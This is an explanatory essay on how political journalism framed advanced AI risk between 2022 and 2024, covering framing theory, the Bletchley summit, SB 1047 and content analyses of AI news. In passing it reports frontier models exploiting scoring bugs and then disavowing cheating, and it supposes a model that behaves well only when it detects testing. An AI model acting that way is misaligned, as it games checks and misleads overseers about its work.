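# How political press coverage framed advanced AI risk, and what it did to public opinion

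## What a news frame is and how it could change views of AI risk

Between 2022 and 2024, the possible dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), previously covered mostly in the technology pages, became a subject of political news. Reporters who follow parties, legislation and lobbying began writing about them too, and brought the habits of political reporting, which often focuses on who is gaining and who is losing. Political coverage here means news from political reporters or political outlets, plus other news centred on governments, parties, legislation and lobbying. It excludes product, business and science news about AI.

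Whether that coverage changed public opinion is an empirical question, and answering it requires some terms from AI safety and the study of political communication.

### AI risk, alignment and oversight

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable AI systems will cause a catastrophe, such as loss of human control or human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for policymakers, reports that some researchers find extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

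Much of the dispute is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to reach the spot rather than the coin, which nobody could have told from its training scores. The concern is that the same kind of error could do harm in a system that can write software, spend money and work for days unsupervised. A system can also go wrong without misreading what people want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of doing the task, although the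 same models disavowed cheating when asked.

Oversight here means the rules and institutions that governments use to test, restrict or hold to account the developers of advanced AI. Engineers also use the word to mean people or other software monitoring an AI system. A government can order companies to test their models before anyone has solved alignment, but the tests will only be as good as engineers' ability to spot a misaligned model.

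### One bill, three openings

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience). A frame can define a problem, identify its causes, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though many frames do only some of this. Omissions also shape a frame. Entman observed that before the Gulf War, American coverage weighed going to war soon against relying on sanctions and probably going to war later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because leading politicians were not arguing for it.

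Scholars of political news distinguish two frames that recur across subjects. An issue frame focuses on the problem, the proposals and their likely effects. A strategy frame focuses on political actors' motives, tactics, and gains or losses. Horse-race coverage is strategy coverage that reports who is ahead and who is behind.

Researchers use the terms "game frame" and "strategy frame" differently, which matters when comparing studies. In *The framing of politics as strategy and game*, Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese (2012) found that most researchers treat the two as synonyms. They would keep "game frame" for stories about winners, losers and polls, and "strategy frame" for stories about motives and tactics, because the evidence of harmful effects is stronger for stories about motives. Using "strategy frame" to cover both is more practical for AI news, since one article about a bill can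 easily contain both.

The race metaphor, which describes AI development as a contest between companies or countries, can appear in either kind of frame. Suppose a Senate committee has just approved an AI safety bill. Three reporters might begin their stories as follows (the bill and the openings are fictional).

> A bill before the Senate would make companies test their most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before release. A new federal office would review the results and could block the release of any model that failed. Some engineers doubt that the tests would catch a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

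> The sponsor of the Senate's AI safety bill won a committee vote on Tuesday, outmanoeuvring party leaders who had hoped to spare their technology donors a fight before the election. Aides on both sides now count enough votes to pass the bill.

> American companies lead their Chinese rivals in advanced AI by a few months. Opponents of an AI safety bill before the Senate warn that it could hand that lead to Beijing by delaying American models for tests that China does not require.

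All of these statements could be true at once. A reader of the opening about testing learns what the bill does and gets a one-sentence account of a real difficulty of alignment. If the same reader saw the opening about the committee vote instead, they could name the winner and guess at the leaders' motives, but they would have no idea what the companies would have to do. In the opening about China, the problem is delay rather than dangerous models, so the natural remedy is a weaker bill or none.

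Aalberg and colleagues say coders should give extra weight to the headline and opening when deciding which frame dominates a story. By that rule, the story about testing has an issue frame and the story about the committee vote has a strategy frame. The China story is harder to classify because it describes a likely effect of the bill, which is substance, but is also about who is ahead. Aalberg and colleagues treat the language of sports and war as a sign of the game frame. A study that counts every mention of an "AI race" as strategy coverage will therefore report more of it than a study that codes the metaphor separately.

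Critics think the race metaphor itself does harm. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* (2024), Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl apply an old criticism of election coverage to AI, arguing that a focus on who is winning pushes aside questions about safety and effects on the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race rationale also weakens momentum for international coordination. Roth and Voitl's case relies on research about elections, so it is a reason to test the race metaphor on readers of AI news but can't replace that test.

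### How news can move opinion

The amount of coverage an issue gets can affect how important people consider it, apart from how the coverage is framed. This effect is called agenda-setting. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) say that agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, while framing affects how they think about it. Agenda-setting works through memory, because an issue that has taken up a reader's time comes to mind more easily later. They suggest that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, whereas framing probably requires some attention to the content. Someone who scrolls past fifty headlines about the AI bill could end up thinking AI is important without having absorbed anyone's account of it.

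Framing instead works by connecting two ideas, such as tax rates and unemployment, so that the reader accepts that one bears on the other. Scheufele and Tewksbury point out that the connection fails if the reader lacks one of the ideas and the story does not supply it. That probably puts coverage of alignment at a disadvantage. Readers already know what an ambitious politician or a race is, but many have no notion of a machine that has learned the wrong goal, so a reporter has to explain it before the frame can influence them.

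The classic demonstration of framing changed only how an outcome was described. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same outcome as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. Journalists mostly practise emphasis framing, in which the writer stresses some considerations over others, so the content itself differs. Entman cites opinion surveys in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

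The difference limits what one can conclude from experiments. The story about testing and the story about the committee vote contain different facts, so if readers of one support the bill more, the facts alone may be the reason. Scheufele and Tewksbury complained that such a broad definition turns most persuasion into framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar went further, arguing that the concept had come to cover so many media effects that it explained little. Emphasis is still the right thing to study in AI news because it is what reporters choose, but an experiment on emphasis tests wording and information together.

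Strategy stories often also contain party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand. Supporters may use these cues to form their own views. A loyal voter who knows nothing about AI testing can learn from the committee story that the leadership dislikes the bill, and may oppose it for that reason alone. An apparent effect of the strategy frame could therefore be an effect of the cue.

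Politicisation, unlike a single cue, is the process by which an issue becomes visible, contested between political actors and relevant to the public. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, take its three conditions from earlier political science: competing positions, intensity of coverage, and resonance with the public. They judged that the sharp growth in AI news had already met the intensity condition. Intense coverage does not guarantee the other two, since newspapers can write constantly about a subject that voters ignore. Calling an issue politicised is a weaker claim than calling it partisan, because an issue can divide companies from campaigners, or one wing of a party from another, without dividing one party's voters from another's.

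### From event to opinion

Political coverage could have changed support for oversight only if events reached political reporters, the reporters chose a frame, people saw the stories, their beliefs changed, and their support for oversight changed as a result. No single method covers all of these steps.

Counts of stories by date and news desk can show when events reached political reporters. If congressional correspondents write twice as much about AI in the month after a hearing, the hearing probably contributed to the increase. But the counts cannot separate the hearing's effect from that of a product launch in the same week, or show who brought the subject to the reporters' attention. Scheufele and Tewksbury note that interest groups and policymakers try to influence both the volume and the character of coverage. Tracing that influence takes interviews or documents.

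Evidence about which frames reporters chose comes from content analysis, in which people or software systematically code a defined sample of texts. The results are only as good as the sample. Allaham and colleagues collected 921,057 web addresses of articles from outlets in six countries, kept 178,172 after removing press-release sites and news aggregators, and retrieved 31,252 articles. The rest were behind paywalls or had dead links. Such a sample represents free news better than subscription news, which includes some specialist political reporting.

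Coding stories by frame does not show why reporters chose those frames, but earlier research suggests some reasons. According to the studies that Aalberg and colleagues review, strategy stories are easier to finish on deadline and cheaper than research into policy, and they let reporters look independent of politicians' own messages. They also supply conflict and novelty, while analysis of proposals can seem stale. Most of this research concerns election campaigns. In Danish public-service news from 1983 to 2005, issue coverage dominated outside election periods, so it would be rash to assume without counting that stories about AI bills were strategy stories. Counting frames also does not measure their effect on readers. Entman warned that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences what audiences think, because readers bring their own mental categories to it.

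Researchers can use surveys of news habits, audience figures or browsing records to find out whether people saw the stories. Survey respondents misremember what they have read. Browsing records avoid that problem, but they do not show whether someone read a page closely or just opened and closed it.

Changes in belief are the hardest link to establish, and each of the usual study designs has a weakness. In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to read different stories, which allows a claim about cause. However, participants have to read what they are given, often see only one article, and are commonly surveyed minutes later, without seeing a competing story. In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people more than once. This can show whether heavy readers of AI news grew more worried than others, but it cannot easily rule out that people who were already becoming worried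 went looking for AI news. In a repeated poll, researchers ask a new sample the same question each time. This tracks opinion across the country but does not identify who changed their views or why.

Results from these designs can also seem to conflict when they are compatible. If a story raises worry by four percentage points among its readers, and one adult in ten reads it, national worry rises by 0.4 points. A poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, will almost certainly miss that change. A story can therefore affect its readers while the polls stay flat, so an effect found in an experiment does not prove that the news changed national opinion.

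Support for oversight needs separate evidence, because people can change their beliefs about AI without changing their policy preferences. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and had them choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. A proposal that put safety before innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The researchers varied the proposals' features experimentally, so they can attribute the difference to the safety aim, but they did not vary how frightened people were. Respondents who saw AI as riskier favoured safety more strongly, but this correlation does not establish that news which raised their worry would also have raised their support for oversight.

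### Worry, understanding and support

Worry about AI, understanding of alignment and support for oversight are different outcomes, and a poll on one is poor evidence about the others. A worried respondent may be thinking of job losses or fake videos and may never have heard of alignment. Another may support strict rules because they distrust large companies. An engineer may understand alignment in detail, be very worried, and still oppose a particular bill because its tests would not work.

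Lundgren and Tallberg measured perceived risk, self-described knowledge of AI and agreement that AI requires regulation as separate items. People who saw high risk supported regulation more, and so did people who called themselves knowledgeable. This makes it harder to attribute support to fear or ignorance alone, but people sometimes misjudge what they know, and knowing about AI in general is different from understanding alignment. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), interest in AI and actively searching for information helped to explain who was aware of European Union rules, but did not translate directly into support for regulation.

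The distinction matters because strategy coverage could push the outcomes in different directions. Frequent stories about a fight over AI safety might raise worry through agenda-setting without teaching readers what the fight was about. They might also lower support for oversight if readers concluded that the people proposing it were only seeking advantage, which is roughly what research on other political news suggests would happen.

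Understanding is the outcome that ordinary polls measure worst, because agreement with a statement such as "AI could threaten humanity" does not show what the respondent imagines. A better question would ask why an AI system might do serious harm even though nobody told it to and no part of it had broken. Respondents understand alignment if they answer that the system may have learned a different goal from the one its makers intended, but not if they answer "hackers", even if they strongly support the bill.

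## How AI risk became a political story, 2022 to 2024

AI risk usually reached political reporters when scientists or company executives made an alarming claim in public and a politician had to respond. The main events were:

| Date | Event | The political question |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT | Do governments need to respond at all? |
| Late March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in training the most powerful models | Will the White House regulate AI? |
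| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies in the US Senate | Should AI developers need a licence? |
| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction | Which government will take the lead? |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | How far can a president go without Congress? |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | What did the governments agree, and who gained? |
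| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 | Will a Democratic governor defy the industry? |

### The White House briefing of 30 March 2023

The press at first covered ChatGPT as a product. The first prominent demand on politicians came in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and many researchers and executives signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies alignment, argued in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short.

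Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at the White House briefing on 30 March. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" that was under way.

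Doocy then said an expert had predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned the process again. He asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, and she soon thanked him for the drama and called on someone else.

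His opening question about policy was fair, and it got a partial answer. The question about self-awareness was irrelevant, because a system can pursue the wrong goal without being aware of anything, as the coin-collecting agent did. Nobody in the exchange explained why an AI system might kill people.

Asher (2023) put the laughter in the headline of a story for *The Independent*, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy and misdated it to Friday. Neither quite fits the strategy frame, since both focused on a performance rather than on anyone's motives or prospects. Doocy's own outlet, Fox News, quoted Yudkowsky's actual prediction in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The prediction included a condition Doocy had left out, that someone builds a superhumanly intelligent system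 under anything like current circumstances.

Five days later the administration raised the subject itself. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for 4 April announced a meeting between Biden and advisers to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI. The first reporter Jean-Pierre called on asked about the expulsion of Democratic lawmakers in Tennessee.

### The Senate hearing and Sunak's turn to AI safety

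On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license developers of the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had opened the hearing by playing an AI imitation of his own voice. He later quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Blumenthal had replaced the risk of extinction with the more familiar risk of unemployment, and a reporter who only quoted the exchange would have repeated the substitution.

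Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was easy to quote but did not explain how extinction might happen.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had already begun to use similar language. On 24 May he met the heads of the same three companies. The government's account of the meeting, quoted in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In June he went to Washington and announced that Britain would host a summit.

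People disputed Sunak's motives from the start, though each of their explanations could be partly right. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reported that many researchers and campaigners thought he took his position to court technology companies, and that observers in Britain thought he was an unpopular leader trying to improve his image. The same article quoted Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, who said Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the Group of Seven (G7) leading democracies. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, said Sunak had only begun sounding the alarm in earnest after the March letter.

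Sunak set out his case on 26 October, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said AI could help terrorists build weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models, so Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test them. The government would not rush to regulate, he said, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand.

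Reporters framed Sunak's speech in very different ways. The Associated Press story, *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* (Chan, 2023), led with the choice between regulating now and understanding the technology first, which is an issue frame. *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, in the trade publication Computer Weekly, opened with experts who thought he was still paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to existing harms. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023), in the political magazine *The Spectator*, summarised his argument fairly but called him "Dr Doom" and reported that some in Downing Street hoped his fluency on technology would win him political points.

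The New European's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI* was almost entirely about Sunak's motives. It presented his speech as a job application from a man about to lose an election, and its main evidence was that another British politician had gone to work for Meta. Sunak did take advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, so the article was right about where he would go. But that does not establish why he gave the speech, and he could have wanted a job and still been right about the risk.

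### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The summit produced the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced models. They also named as a possible source of substantial risk "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a technical problem that had been treated as a joke in the White House briefing room seven months earlier.

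An earlier draft, dated 16 October, was blunter. Milligan and Deutsch obtained it for Bloomberg (*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, 2023). In it, the issue of control was that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text uses the word "alignment" but omits that description, which a general reader would need to picture the problem. The negotiators also changed "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities". It is unclear from the two texts who asked for the changes.

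Sunak also announced that some governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing models before release, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair a report on the state of the science. South Korea and France would host further summits. None of this was binding regulation, which the summit had not aimed to produce.

Several reports focused on these results. Reuters' *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) opened with the declaration and who had agreed to it. In *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, for the Associated Press, Kinnard (2023) described the agreements, called the achievements "arguably modest" and noted that China had missed the second day. The *New York Times* initially asked in its headline whether leaders could get a handle on AI. About two hours later, the editors had changed the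 headline to *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Harm* (The New York Times, 2023), moved the declaration up and added its sentence on catastrophe.

Yet neither Kinnard nor that version of the *New York Times* report mentioned alignment. Readers of a story with an issue frame can learn what governments decided without learning what the danger is. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave a fuller explanation. It described how future models might develop goals at odds with their instructions, and why training based on human feedback might fail once models exceed human abilities. It also reported that participants considered current systems relatively easy to control.

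Television may have carried even less about the danger. Writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill said in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that driverless cars and potential cancer cures had dominated prime-time news. Gill gave no count of broadcasts, but the observation is a reason not to assume that a summit about catastrophe produced headlines about catastrophe everywhere.

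### Legacy, Washington and Elon Musk

Other reports treated the summit as a test of Sunak. The headline of *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite* (2023) also referred to "a new dividing line with Labour". *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI* (Hayward, 2023), in the *New Statesman*, described a Labour policy announced that morning, which would require companies to report to a regulator before training models above a certain capability threshold. Hayward judged Labour's caution closer to the public mood, but found the details of its policy unclear and doubted that the subject would matter much to voters who could not pay their bills. The piece compared the parties' positions, but it also informed readers about a specific proposal for oversight.

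Britain's rivalry with Washington made a livelier story. On the first day of the summit, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a US safety institute, days after Sunak had promised the world's first. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London the same day. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) presented these events as signs that the US was reluctant to let Britain lead. It reported that Harris had spoken away from the conference to get more press attention, and quoted the British academic Anand Menon as saying the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit".

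The evidence for a snub was mixed. Bloomberg also quoted a British official who said that Washington had disclosed its plans months before and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. Hayward rejected the idea of a snub because the summit was meant to bring more attention to AI. Kinnard reported that the same institute would draw up testing standards and work with its British counterpart. Readers of that report would learn that two governments were now preparing to test AI models, whereas Bloomberg's readers might mainly conclude that Sunak had lost ground.

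Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London after the summit closed. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called the interview the biggest celebrity draw. Musk had said at Bletchley that it was not clear to him whether people could control something far more intelligent than themselves, which is close to the central question of alignment. But the BBC's *There will come a point when no job is needed* took its headline from his prediction about work, and Mediaite's *Elon Musk And Rishi Sunak Talk Robot Kill-Switches At AI Safety Summit* collected reactions from bemused journalists, one of whom called it among the "maddest" events he had covered. According to the BBC, Downing Street barred journalists' questions and television cameras and released its own footage. Reporters therefore could not question either man about safety, which left Downing Street little reason to complain if they wrote about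 the spectacle.

### Harris, Biden and present harms

The contest for attention involved a real disagreement about priorities. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan, for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, or for a father when he is wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

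Harris was partly arguing about what "existential" means. She widened the subject to harms already happening to people, which many campaigners thought the summit had neglected. But she did not mention loss of control. The catastrophes she described were ones that people would cause with AI, so a listener would have learnt nothing about alignment. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* opened with her argument, while The Washington Times (2023) opened with her claim that the Biden administration would lead in setting international rules.

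Reporters sometimes made the gap between the two governments look wider than it was. ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's "doomsday scenarios" with the "tangible problems" that occupied the White House. But Sunak's institute was also meant to study bias and misinformation, and Biden's executive order dealt with catastrophic risk too. The order required developers of advanced models to notify the government and share their safety test results. It set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, because of the danger of engineered pathogens.

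The order came two days before the summit, which made it easy to write about as a move against Sunak. In *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, Nover framed it that way in the headline and the closing paragraphs, which presented Sunak as a leader with dire polling who needed a success. Most of the rest of the article is about policy. Nover explained that Biden could direct agencies but could not make new law, and quoted one critic who thought the order too weak on police use of AI and another who thought it would burden small companies. A coder who went by the headline would classify this as a strategy story, yet it told readers more about the order than many shorter issue-framed reports could have.

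### Why reporters turned to conflict, and what they added

General habits of political reporting, such as the preference for stories that are quick to finish, explain some of this. The subject probably strengthened those habits. A political correspondent could find out where Harris spoke and what her staff hoped to gain, but not whether humanity might lose control of AI, and the scientists who might have settled the question disagreed. Writing about motives let reporters stick to what they knew and avoid taking a side.

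Reporters could not compare two well-known party programmes on AI, as they can on taxation. Labour did not publish its tougher line until the second day of the summit, and in the United States neither party had a settled view of extinction risk. Reporters therefore wrote about individuals such as Sunak and Musk in place of party positions. The declaration also contained no specific obligations for reporters to cost or to test against the objections of those who would have to comply.

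Politicians supplied much of the conflict. Sunak boasted that Britain was doing "far more than other countries", and Raimondo told the summit that "we will compete as nations". British reporters also had reason to be wary of ministers' claims like these. Ciaran Martin defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, but observed that any announcement from British ministers tended to provoke a torrent of cynicism after years of damage to the state's reputation.

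The same habits produced information that product reviews and science stories seldom contain. Bloomberg obtained the draft declaration through its political contacts, and without it nobody outside the negotiations could have seen how the language on control changed. An unnamed source told ITPro Today that Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders invited. Political reporters also pressed Sunak on the weakest point in his case, that he warned of catastrophe but proposed no law. This challenge concerned oversight as well as his motives and consistency. The Independent described reporters grilling him on the lack of binding rules, and Tudorache told ITPro Today that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then do nothing about it.

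### California's SB 1047

In 2024 a California bill gave reporters specific legal duties and penalties to write about, which Bletchley had not. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

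The bill passed the legislature in August and went to Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Musk, who by then was backing Donald Trump for president, supported it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Both sides had their own polls. Politico had been reporting since the previous autumn on the wealthy funders behind AI safety advisers in Washington.

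The alliances were unusual enough to be news, and the press could cover whether Newsom would sign the bill as a horse race. But the alliances gave voters little guidance, because the issue had become political without dividing the parties, and a Democrat could find prominent Democrats on either side.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this was an argument for regulating more models. Someone who had followed only the political contest might have missed that, and known only that he had sided with Pelosi and most of the big companies.

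## What content analyses found in the coverage

The stories about Bletchley and SB 1047 don't show how reporters usually covered AI risk. Several research teams have coded samples of AI news from this period or just before it, and found that extinction and loss of control took up a small part of the coverage, while harms such as job losses, fraud and discrimination took up much more. British headlines in the first months of 2023 were much more alarming than that. None of the teams reported how often journalists framed AI risk as a strategy story, so the counts describe AI news in general far better than political coverage.

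### Which harms the news reported

The most detailed figures come from Allaham and colleagues, whose sample runs from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news around the world, for 40 terms such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "driverless car". Of the 921,057 web addresses they found, 31,252 yielded an article they could analyse. They gave these to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, which worked in three steps:

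1. It judged whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. It found one in 20,935 articles.
2. It wrote a one-sentence summary of every harm in those articles, which produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.
3. It sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk.

The percentages below are shares of the 12,385 articles that reported a harm, so they don't measure how much AI news was negative. One article can count in several categories. The six-country column combines the study's counts for the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

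| Category | What it includes | Six countries | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Job losses, inequality, concentrated power, weak regulation | 36% | 37% | 37% |
| Malicious use | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | Biased decisions, hate speech | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misaligned goals, dangerous abilities, unreliable or opaque systems | 19% | 20% | 19% |
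| Misinformation | False answers, loss of shared facts | 19% | 20% | 18% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked data, hacked AI systems | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human control over decisions | 9% | 9% | 11% |

Socioeconomic harm ranks first in the combined column because American outlets supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, malicious use ranks first.

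The fourth row covers more than alignment. It includes AI systems that pursue their own goals, but also chatbots that break down or give bad advice. Other parts of advanced AI risk fall under other headings. An article about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen belongs under malicious use, and one about companies releasing unsafe models to beat their competitors belongs under socioeconomic harm. The share of coverage about advanced AI risk could therefore be higher or lower than 19 percent.

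*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, comes closer to the subject because it has a separate category for existential risk, covering extinction, loss of control and misalignment. The team retrieved 42,853 articles from 27 countries, of which 16,312 reported a harm. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent of those, or about 1,180 articles, which is just under 3 percent of everything retrieved. Economic risks appeared in 25 percent of the articles that reported a harm, and deception or manipulation, especially in politics, in 18.5 percent. The share for existential risk was 9 percent in Europe and 6.7 percent in North America.

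Allaham and colleagues conclude that news outlets paid more attention to tangible present harms than to public figures' warnings about superintelligence. That seems right as an average over nearly three years, but such an average can obscure a burst of stories in a single week, such as the one in which Altman and other executives signed the statement on extinction. The counts also record only whether an article mentions a risk, so a single sentence about extinction counts as much as a full explanation.

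### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States

For the American articles in the six-country sample, Allaham and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news outlets on a scale from left to right. Malicious use appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36 percent of those from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles on the right and 25 percent on the left. Socioeconomic harm was more common on the left (37 percent) than on the right (26 percent), although centre-right outlets covered it most (40 percent). Misinformation appeared in 21 percent of articles on the right and 22 percent on the left.

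Right-wing and left-wing outlets often meant different things by the same risk. When covering malicious use, right-wing outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke" or use it to "push a leftist agenda". Left-wing outlets warned that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media" and help conspiracy theorists spread false claims of voter fraud. Very few of the left-wing articles discussed AI helping terrorists build biological weapons.

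In coverage of discrimination, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants, and on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because of a facial recognition error.

Coverage of AI system safety had no such partisan vocabulary, but left-wing and right-wing outlets emphasised different risks. The left-wing outlets sampled tended to write about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose "crude guardrails" were easy to break, while the right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in harm-reporting articles from right-wing outlets (9.1 percent) than in those from left-wing outlets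 (6.8 percent).

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they reflect a few conservative commentary sites more than what most conservatives read. Right-wing outlets supplied only 5.8 percent of the American articles, or about 460, and 430 of those came from five websites: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. NewsBusters exists to document liberal bias in the media and, as would be expected, it found liberal bias in chatbots. The ratings placed Forbes and Fox Business at the centre-right, outside this group.

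Some of the politicised wording in the quoted phrases could be GPT-4o's paraphrase of an article, because the model summarised the harms in its own words before anyone compared them. Allaham and colleagues give examples of such wording but don't report how often it appeared. They see signs that AI risk is becoming politicised, and their examples do show outlets taking opposed positions.

### What paywalls and the classifier could have changed

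Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles left after their filter, and paywalls exclude some outlets more than others. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC together account for 30 percent of the American articles that reported a harm. Roll Call, which covers Congress, accounts for 13 of 7,983 articles. In Britain, *The Guardian*, whose news is free to read online, supplied 38 percent.

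The sample therefore includes plenty of business and general news but little specialist political news. Subscription services for people in politics probably wrote more about legislation and catastrophic risk, so the study probably understates coverage of both. The search terms may have a similar effect. "Facial recognition", "virtual reality" and "driverless car" bring in many articles unrelated to advanced AI, and each one that reports a harm reduces the share for extinction.

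The classifier is a separate source of error. Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o against their own coding with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses relevant cases or includes irrelevant ones. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at spotting articles that described an effect of AI. In the next step, the researchers found its summaries satisfactory for 48 of the 50 articles they checked. It then scored 0.90 at sorting harms into categories. Its score for AI system safety was a perfect 1.00, but this rests on few examples because the test used only 300 harms across all seven categories.

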